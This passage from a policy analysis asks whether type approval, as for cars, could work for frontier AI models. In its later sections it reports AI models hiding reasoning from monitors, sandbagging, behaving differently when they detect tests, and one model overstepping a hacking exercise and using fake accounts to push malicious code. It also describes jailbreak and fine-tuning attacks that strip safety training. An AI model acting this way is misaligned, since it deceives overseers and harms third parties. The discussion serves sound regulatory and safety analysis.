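The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do this, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a voluntary code of practice. Most of the large American developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. By the day of release, it normally sends a report explaining why the model meets those criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Independent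 evaluators must also test the model, unless it resembles one that the company has already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

The report resembles a safety case, but the company doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much like NHTSA's over cars already on sale, although M's developer must give the AI Office a fuller explanation than an American carmaker gives NHTSA.

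### China's filing system

China's rules come closest to type approval. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that can influence opinion. In practice, it needs the consent of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before launch. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also question the models directly.

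The technical standard for these assessments sets pass marks. In the version published in 2024, the company tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer.

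So China has both a numerical standard and official checks before release. But the standard mainly concerns content the state objects to, such as attacks on the socialist system, as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass it and still be very good at hacking. The measures also exempt models a company uses only internally, so they would not cover M before its public launch.

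Even so, the Chinese standard shows that a state can set a pass mark for a general-purpose model once it has decided which answers to prevent. To do the same for biological weapons, it would have to decide which answers give a would-be attacker real help, which is harder than judging whether an answer breaks a censorship rule.

### Self-certification with parts missing

Outside China, a developer can generally release a model on its own judgement and answer to the authorities afterwards, as an American carmaker does. But self-certification works for cars partly because NHTSA sets precise standards and tests some cars itself.

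An American headlamp maker certifies that its headlamps meet the same candela limits as its competitors' headlamps. M's developer would certify that it follows a framework it wrote itself, and a rival with a much more permissive framework could comply just as fully. Customers and regulators would learn that both companies had followed their own frameworks, but not which model was safer.

Today's frontier AI rules also lack routine government testing. NHTSA tests few vehicles, but any manufacturer knows its model might be among them. The three state laws create no comparable programme of random tests. The AI Office may evaluate a model, but the Act doesn't require it to test a sample each year. The federal framework provides for tests, but a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part.

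The rules on incidents are closer to those for cars. The state laws and the EU AI Act require companies to report serious incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force told companies in October to do the same. But NHTSA can compare manufacturers' reports with crash data and consumer complaints, while an AI regulator would often depend on the company to notice the incident.

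Lawsuits may eventually make careless certification expensive. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs don't accept that the autonomy of OpenAI's system is a sufficient defence. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Product liability law is more settled for carmakers, so they can better predict what a false certificate might cost them.

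The same breach illustrates the pressure on a company that certifies its own product. According to a New York Times report cited by Duball, OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier, while executives pressed for faster testing. A car company can face the same temptation, but its engineers can point to a fixed standard.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In late 2026 two developers gave outsiders much closer access than any of these American laws require. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

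OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

A technical service has less freedom to criticise its client in public, since its report normally goes into the approval authority's file. METR used its greater freedom in October, when it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing non-public examples, METR also believed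 that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

In other respects the evaluators are less independent than a technical service:

- An approval authority designates a technical service. The developers chose their evaluators themselves, and no public body has accredited them for this work.
- A technical service tests against a regulation. OpenAI's evaluators negotiate with the company over what they will examine.
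- If a headlamp fails, the authority must refuse approval. If METR concludes that M is dangerous, it can warn the company and the public, but it cannot stop the release.

The comparison with banks also makes the arrangement look more independent than it is. A bank examiner works for the state and has a legal right to inspect the bank, while the evaluators depend on an agreement with the AI company. Some technical services have a similar conflict of interest, since manufacturers choose and pay them. But a laboratory that loses one carmaker as a client can work for another, while an evaluator has fewer alternatives because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

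These evaluators could still help an approval authority, because they see models during development and can watch how a company uses them internally. If the authority designated them, set the scope of their work and received their full reports, they would resemble a technical service with unusually good access.

### Licences for the riskiest models

Several researchers have proposed that governments decide whether a model can be released. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly through publication or theft. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make sure companies comply with them, and gain more insight into how models are developed.

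To ensure compliance, Anderljung and colleagues discussed voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with the power to punish violations, and licences for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them. Licensing lets the government act before anyone gets hurt, which matters most for open-weight models. But they presented it as an option for the most dangerous activities, and warned that it could overburden developers whose models posed smaller risks.

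Their first problem also limits what a licence can achieve, because if a dangerous ability is hard to detect, the licensing authority may miss it too. So they also wanted companies to repeat the risk assessment whenever important new information about a model emerged after release.

### An aviation authority for AI

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a full approval process modelled on the FAA's certification of aircraft. A company would need the consent of an imagined Federal AI Administration to move from each phase to the next.

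1. **Ideation.** The company plans a model, consults the agency informally and reports how much computation it intends to use. Only projects above 10²⁶ operations normally go further.
2. **Before training.** The company describes the model, the training timetable, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also predicts what the model will be able to do at set points during training. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks these claims before the agency authorises training.
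3. **Training.** The company trains under monitoring. Meanwhile the agency draws up the requirements that the model must meet, and the company plans experiments to show that it meets them.
4. **Compliance.** The company runs the experiments and the agency verifies the results. If they are satisfactory, the agency issues a card with the conditions for deployment.
5. **After deployment.** The company maintains the required safety and security measures. If the model turns out to be unsafe, the agency can order a recall.

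The scheme gives M's developer a reason to forecast M's abilities honestly, because an error in either direction costs it money. If it overestimates them, it has to pay for protection it doesn't need, and if it underestimates them, the agency may pause training. A large error would also show the agency that nobody understands M very well.

Salvador argues that AI suits approval because developers already work in similar phases and few projects are large enough to need it. He also thinks approval would make companies share what they know about safety. The agency could reduce the risk that a foreign state steals the finished weights by checking security before training starts, because a check just before release would come too late.

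He supports using aviation as a model by noting that American commercial flights had caused only two deaths since 2010. That figure excludes the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, because they happened abroad. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also do much to keep flying safe, so the safety record cannot show how much certification contributed.

Salvador names five major difficulties:

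- A company might use a model without permission, for example internally.
- The agency needs a complete and specific list of requirements that would make a model ready for release.
- Someone has to design reliable experiments for each requirement.
- A threshold based on computation may fail to separate dangerous models from safe ones.
- The process must not slow American innovation too much.

His example of how quickly a size limit can become outdated is Gopher, the best language model of 2021, which had 280 billion weights. By late 2023, a model with only 7 billion outperformed it on a widely used test. If small models keep catching up like this, a fixed threshold will either miss dangerous models or, once lowered, bring the agency more applications than it can handle.

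The lack of requirements and experiments is a more fundamental problem. An aircraft engineer can apply a known load to a wing and see whether it holds, but the agency would have to work out M's requirements while M was already in training. Salvador therefore treats better evaluations and clearer conditions for release as urgent, because approval can't succeed without them.

### A drug regulator for AI

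American drug approval began after a disaster. Salvador recounts that in 1937 a company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling new drugs. The company had chosen the wrong tests, and an AI developer that writes its own framework could make the same mistake.

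Today the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires laboratory studies and then several phases of clinical trials, often with thousands of patients. Its experts usually take six to ten months to review an application.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined whether approval regulation would suit AI. They define it as a government licence that depends on a minimum set of experiments. They had some sympathy for the idea but concluded that simply copying the FDA would suit frontier AI poorly.

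One reason is that the product is hard to define. A pill contains the same compound in every pharmacy, but other companies can retrain M, connect it to new tools or build it into their own services. Responsibility is spread among these companies, so the applicant may not control how people use the model.

The harms also differ. A drug mostly endangers the people who take it, and a trial can compare them with patients who do not. M could harm people who never used it, and nobody can estimate the probability of some possible disasters, even roughly. Researchers cannot run a trial that exposes half its participants to a possible pandemic. Carpenter and Ezell therefore recommend that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve their testing methods before settling on approval.

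### Objections to approval

The largest developers could probably bear the direct cost. Frontier models cost so much to develop that even an examination ten times as expensive as a car's would add only a few per cent to the total. A new company might struggle more. Salvador acknowledges that small firms may need subsidies and the regulator would need enough money and talent to review applications quickly.

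Critics also worry that large firms would shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements, and several of Anderljung's co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. A company that can afford a large compliance department has less to fear from a demanding licence, though this does not make Altman's or the co-authors' arguments wrong.

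Voluntary schemes are open to the same influence. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that big companies previewed the federal testing framework while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition from the left and right demanded the framework's publication. A public standard with equal access to the tests would protect against capture better than a private arrangement, whether or not the government also had to approve the model.

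Delay is a more serious problem. In 2024 Salvador estimated that developers released a new generation every one to two years, and releases have since become more frequent. A review as long as the FDA's could leave M outdated on the day of its launch. Salvador would avoid some of this delay by having the agency work alongside the developer during training. But if the experiments revealed a problem, the developer would still have to delay M's release to fix it, while a competitor abroad went ahead. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. It would therefore be especially reluctant to risk letting a foreign competitor get ahead.

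Whether the delay does more harm than good depends on what it prevents. Delaying a safe model by six months deprives people of a useful product, but delaying an open-weight model that can help someone start an epidemic may prevent damage that no later recall could undo. A regulator could reduce needless delay by examining only models with a realistic chance of having such abilities, if it could identify them in time.

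The lack of standards is the hardest objection to answer, because money and staff alone will not fix it. Under self-certification, M's developer can use its own framework instead. An approval authority would have to rely on its officials' judgement, and two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The authority could still refuse M, but it might be unable to tell the developer what to change to pass.

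## What exactly would be approved, and when would a change need new approval?

When a company applies for approval of a headlamp, it lists the lamp's characteristics in the information document, and those characteristics define the type. States would need a similar list for M, the imagined AI model. Otherwise nobody could tell whether next year's M was still the model the authority had approved.

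What belongs on the list is partly a matter of convention. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) found no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. They suggest looking at the model's behaviour. If M's developer moves it to faster chips and its answers stay the same, a regulator has little reason to call it a new model.

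### Same weights, different behaviour

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay fixed. This complicates approving the weights, though they seem the natural thing to approve because they are what training produces.

Adding a few words to a prompt can greatly improve a model's performance. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and an OpenAI model's accuracy on one test rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. Tools can matter just as much. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo an interface for searching, editing and testing code, and it fixed 12.5 per cent of a set of real software faults. It had fixed only 1.3 per cent when it had to write each fix in one attempt, using files chosen by a keyword search that often missed the right ones.

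More computation per answer also improves a model's performance. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model solved 74 per cent of the problems in a difficult school mathematics contest with one attempt at each, and 83 per cent when the most common answer from 64 attempts counted.

These models are now old, and the tests measured useful skills instead of dangerous ones. But the same methods could make M better at breaking into computer networks, so an authority that tested M without tools and with short answers might badly underestimate it. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by asking companies to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it answers. It also asks them to run lighter evaluations at set trigger points, which can include a change in either.

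Small changes to the weights can also have large effects. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually for a particular purpose. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's paid service, for less than 20 cents. Afterwards the model complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safety training, though less, so screening customers' data for harmful examples would not fully solve the problem.

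### Four possible definitions of a type

A certificate for **the weights alone** would be the most precise, because changing a single number would make the model a different type. But it would not cover the filters, tools or system instructions (the text a developer puts before every conversation). The authority could compensate by testing M in the worst case, with its safeguards removed and good tools attached. That would suit an open-weight release, since users can remove the safeguards and add tools themselves. It could be too strict for a service on the developer's own servers, because M might fail over dangers that its filters reliably prevent.

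Approval could cover **the weights with their safeguards and system instructions**. The authority could then certify that M, as configured, refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The certificate would still not cover new tools, a longer memory, or much of what happens through the API, where customers write their own instructions.

A certificate for **the complete product** would also cover M's tools, its memory and the computation it may use for each answer. The tests would then come closest to what users encounter. But the chatbot and the API might need separate approvals, and the developer would have to report changes constantly. The certificate would also not cover products that other companies build on M.

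Such products can start to behave differently even if nobody modifies them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, gives the example of a hospital that uses four connected AI systems. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and its supplier improves the scoring. Another system uses those scores to determine when to raise an alarm, and may now do so less reliably. A clinic that builds a service on M could have the same problem after an update to M.

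If approval covered the developer's process, the authority would audit the developer's procedures, as under UN Regulation 156. The certificate would stay valid after every change to the model, but it would not show that the model itself was safe.

The complete product is the best choice for the type, because the weights and the rest of the product both affect the risk. An audit of the process would still help decide which small changes the developer could make without seeking approval first.

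Even then, the authority would need something to compare the changed product with. Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, is a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance or the purpose it was assessed for. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment and no defined purpose. Type approval would provide the assessment, but the authority would have to describe M by its measured abilities and limits instead of by a purpose.

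### When another company adapts the model

EU vehicle law already covers products that several companies build in turn, such as a van that one manufacturer sells without a rear body and another turns into an ambulance. Under this multi-stage approval, each company is responsible for its own stage and for any changes it makes to earlier stages. This works partly because the second company can inspect the van and knows which parts it has changed. A bank that fine-tunes M cannot trace the effects of the fine-tuning in the same way.

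Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes over the legal duties of its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

Suppose M's developer trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A customer would then become a provider if it modified M using more than a third of that, or 10²⁶ operations. But if the customer does not know M's total and cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A customer that modified M with 10²⁵ operations would therefore become a provider only if it did not know M's total and could not estimate it.

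The Commission deliberately chose a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below it, which spares small companies the paperwork, but also that the guidelines are not legally binding. Below the threshold, the original provider seems to remain responsible even if it had no part in the change, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). An exception may apply if the customer sells the modified model under its own name.

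The computation used to change a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether the change has made the model dangerous. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's safety training by training it on ten examples, which took far less than a third of the original computation. An approval authority that copied the EU's one-third threshold would let such a change through without new approval.

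The Commission's guidelines treat the original developer differently, counting its model as the same one however much the developer trains it after the first large training run. This makes sense under the AI Act because the developer has to keep assessing the risks and updating the documents. Under type approval, the same rule would be a serious mistake because M could keep its first certificate through years of retraining.

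A better rule would depend on who controls the weights. When a bank fine-tunes M through the API, the modified weights normally stay on the developer's servers. The European Commission says control of the weights may help decide who counts as the modifier. The developer could hold the approval for its whole fine-tuning service, provided it tests each customised version before the customer can use it. If M's weights were public, the bank would need its own approval to offer a modified version. An authority could enforce this requirement against banks but would struggle to enforce it against thousands of anonymous downloaders.

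### Six changes in one year

Suppose the home authority has approved M as a complete product that runs on its developer's servers. M changes six times over the next year. Under the vehicle rules, a revision only updates the file, an extension usually needs further tests, and a new approval starts the process again. The table gives the most plausible treatment of each change and a reason to doubt it.

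| Change to M | Likely treatment | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A new system instruction asks for shorter, franker answers | Revision | M may also refuse fewer dangerous requests |
| A safety patch blocks a newly discovered trick for getting weapons advice | Revision | The patch may block legitimate research or open another gap |
| M can draw on months of conversations instead of one | Extension | Few tests cover behaviour over months |
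| A new tool lets M run programs on rented computers | Extension | The danger may be new enough to need a new approval |
| The developer trains M further on chemistry and programming | New approval | If the training was brief, an extension might do |
| A customer fine-tunes M on its own legal documents | Extension of the developer's approval | If the customer controls the weights, it needs its own approval |

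Under the United Nations vehicle treaty, the test for a revision is whether an "appreciable adverse effect" is unlikely. This works for a headlamp because an engineer can usually predict what a small change will do to the beam. For M, even the change of instruction is hard to judge. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the instructions and code around the model, not the underlying model.

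The longer memory might make M less safe even though it adds no new skill. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers showed that a very long prompt can itself weaken a model's safety training. When they filled prompts with up to 256 invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful questions, the models answered harmful questions too. A handful of dialogues did not have this effect. If M could take in much longer conversations, attackers might be able to use methods that did not work when the authority tested it.

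Further training raises a different problem, because it isn't obvious what "adverse" means when a model becomes more capable. Better brakes make a car safer, but if M gets better at chemistry, it may help both a student and a poisoner. Under the vehicle test, the authority has no way to weigh that benefit against the harm.

The developer's own tests may not reveal the problem either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. The tests before release had generally looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. An authority that relied on those results would probably have seen no appreciable adverse effect.

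The safety patch is easier to classify, but timing matters more because attackers can keep using the trick while the authority considers the patch. The developer should therefore be able to release an urgent patch at once and report it afterwards, as long as it can quickly undo a patch that causes harm.

Regulators could replace some of this guesswork with measurement. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to measure how much a model has changed. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare their abilities or their individual answers. Comparing answers can reveal changes that don't show up in a total score, since two versions may each get 80 questions out of 100 right but fail on different ones. The second way takes less work and estimates the change from a proxy, such as the computation or data used for fine-tuning. Both need a threshold for how much change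 is too much, which the study leaves to policymakers.

The developer might also want to agree on some changes in advance. The EU allows this for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale, if the first assessment covered the expected changes. For M, the agreed changes could include small edits to the instructions or new filters of a known kind, but could hardly include further training. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can limit in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon.

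Finally, the six changes may matter more together than separately. A longer memory and a tool for running programs might together let M pursue a hacking task for weeks, though neither would alone. CERRE suggests that EU officials could periodically check whether many small updates to a high-risk system add up to a substantial one. It also warns that defining a substantial update too broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple and Microsoft, which support the series the report appeared in, have an interest in that argument, but it is reasonable, because many updates fix faults.

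States could reduce disputes by listing the changes that always need tests, such as any change to the weights, any tool that lets M act outside the chat window, and any large increase in memory or computation per answer. An annual test of the complete product would catch some of what the list missed. Under these rules, M would need far more extensions than a headlamp does, so the authority would have to automate most of the tests.

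### Approval before anyone buys

A carmaker can drive a prototype on its test track without type approval, because the prototype mainly endangers the carmaker's own staff. Vehicle approval therefore applies when the car goes on sale. M could harm outsiders long before it goes on sale, if its developer gives it free access to a network or if someone steals the weights.

The gap between the models companies have and the ones they sell seems to be large. Mills reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released, and the models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced hid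 their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, so a certificate needed only for public release would have come too late to prevent it.

Approval at release might make the problem worse. People at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If public release required a demanding examination and internal use required none, the developer would have one more reason to keep M to itself. It could still earn money from M by selling software or scientific results that M produced. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said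 it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

EU law already applies to some models before they are sold. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. Companies plan their computation in advance, so they may have to do this before training starts, but they do not have to wait for permission.

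It is also hard to say when development ends and use begins. CERRE describes how companies put unfinished models on public comparison websites, offer private previews to selected customers or send some users' requests to a new version without a general launch. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It provides a supervised way to run such tests for high-risk systems, but there seems to be no equivalent for general-purpose models. A treaty that required approval "before release" would have the same gap unless it defined release.

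One option is to require approval before training. An authority could not yet test M, but it could check the security of the data centre and the plans for monitoring M during training. Protection against theft has to start at this stage, as *Certified Safe* argues. But the authority would have to rely on the developer's forecast of what M will be able to do, so it might hold up a harmless project or approve one that turns out to be dangerous.

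Approval before internal use would give the authority a real model to examine. But staff have to use a model to test it, so the rule would need a clear starting point, such as when M can first act outside an isolated test environment. Checking compliance would also be difficult, because there is no product on sale for the authority to buy. *Certified Safe* recommends research on tracking large-scale computation and better protection for whistleblowers, both of which could help expose undeclared use.

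The authority could combine these checks by reviewing security before training, running a short set of tests for the most serious dangers before internal use, and carrying out the full examination before public release. The early checks would cause some delay, but the authority could reuse their results in the full examination.

Mutual recognition would do little to enforce the early checks. Its incentive for companies is access to foreign markets, which a developer doesn't need if it only uses M internally. Only the states where the developer trains and runs M could readily stop it, even though a stolen copy or an attack by M could harm people in any other state.

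## Can tests before release support a certificate?

Even after states agreed on what counts as M, the imagined AI model, the approval authority would need tests good enough to justify a certificate. Vehicle regulators have such tests for many hazards, though Volkswagen cheated on one of them for years.

### What makes a vehicle test certifiable

In the UN's frontal crash test, a car hits a deformable barrier at 56 km/h with 40 per cent of its width. Instruments in two dummies measure what happens to the head, chest and legs. The result can support a certificate for four reasons:

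- Regulators have defined the hazard: people in the front seats get hurt when the car collides partly head-on with another.
- Any competent laboratory can repeat the test, because the regulation fixes the speed, the barrier and the dummies.
- There is a pass mark. For example, a score that combines the strength and duration of the head's acceleration must not exceed 1,000.
- Researchers know roughly how the readings relate to injuries on the road. They worked this out from experiments with volunteers and donated bodies, and from real crashes.

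Even for cars, crash test results are only an approximate guide to real injuries. Both dummies have the build of an average man, so a good result is weaker evidence that the car would protect a small, elderly passenger.

### From a test score to a real danger

Some of M's possible dangers are easy to define. Testers can build a copy of a company's network and see whether M breaks in. Helping someone make a biological weapon is much harder to define, because it could mean anything from explaining a textbook to guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work.

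Test scores in biology are also hard to translate into harm. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues tested virologists and AI models on practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent, twice the virologists' score on questions in their own fields. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet.

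So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect, and models have become far more capable since. Repeating the trial for M would take months, and the developer might have a successor ready by then. An authority would therefore probably rely on written tests without knowing how much danger a given score represents.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

A model may score poorly only because the testers used the wrong prompt. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for instance with better prompts, tools or extra training. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even this copy did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high risk.

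This resembles the worst-case selection that vehicle authorities use, and it is probably the best available method for an open-weight model. It works only if the testers are at least as skilled as later attackers, who may have years to find better attacks.

Elicitation is harder still if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 experiment at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), one team trained some models to sandbag, and another team could not reliably identify them. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to the test task restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

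Tests can also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate research have saturated, meaning the models score close to the maximum. Such a test can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that models' research abilities were getting harder to measure.

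### The same test, a different answer

A laboratory that measures the same headlamp twice should get nearly the same reading. An AI model usually picks its words partly at random, and its answers can vary even with the randomness switched off. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, put one question to an open-weight model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. They differed because of how servers group requests, which slightly changes the arithmetic. After the company rewrote that part of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. An authority could require M's developer to make the same change, but it would then be testing M under conditions that differ from ordinary use.

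Results vary more on long tasks, because one early choice can change everything that follows. In 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

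If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the rate AISI observed, a laboratory that ran the test only five times would have a 31 per cent chance of missing the problem. If M did something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A service that handled 100 million similar tasks a day would produce about 100,000 such cases in that time.

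The incident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute could resume most of its work after it tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so the safer tests may also be less realistic.

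### Where to set the pass mark

The strength of safeguards, at least, can be measured in time. AISI measures how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable. States could require M's filters to withstand a qualified team for, say, forty hours. They would have to define "qualified" carefully, because a better team would break the same filters sooner.

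Other thresholds leave more room for interpretation. One of Anthropic's is meant to give early warning when its models become able to automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

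A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows why such a question is hard to settle. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

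### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Even a precise test fails if the product behaves differently in the laboratory than it does in use. Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015, with software that detected the official emissions test. In that test, a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers, so its wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves, which rarely happens on a road. According to the EPA, the software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

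About 11 million Volkswagen diesels worldwide contained software that ran the emissions controls fully when it detected signs of a test and weakened them in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, gave engineers at West Virginia University a small contract to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The engineers put portable equipment in the cars and drove them through Californian cities, on motorways and in the hills. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road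 as well.

The power to withhold approval helped end a fraud by Volkswagen that the approval test had missed. For more than a year, the company blamed technical problems. It recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found little improvement. The EPA and California then made clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the results, and in September 2015 it admitted the fraud. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States, and the affair has cost it more than €30 billion.

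The EPA told manufacturers that it might also test cars under other conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. The European Union had already begun to develop a road test, and made it compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. Portable equipment on the car measures its emissions during a drive of 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways. At first, a diesel could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the road test, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. In 2020 this fell to 1.43 times the laboratory limit for new types, and the remaining margin allows for the lower accuracy of portable equipment.

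### Models that recognise evaluations

AI models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Phoenix's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports, from findings that AISI published in December 2026, that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one test before its release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. An authority therefore could not count on a model failing to notice a test, though the 96 per cent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it considered the possibility.

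Studies of whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested have produced mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

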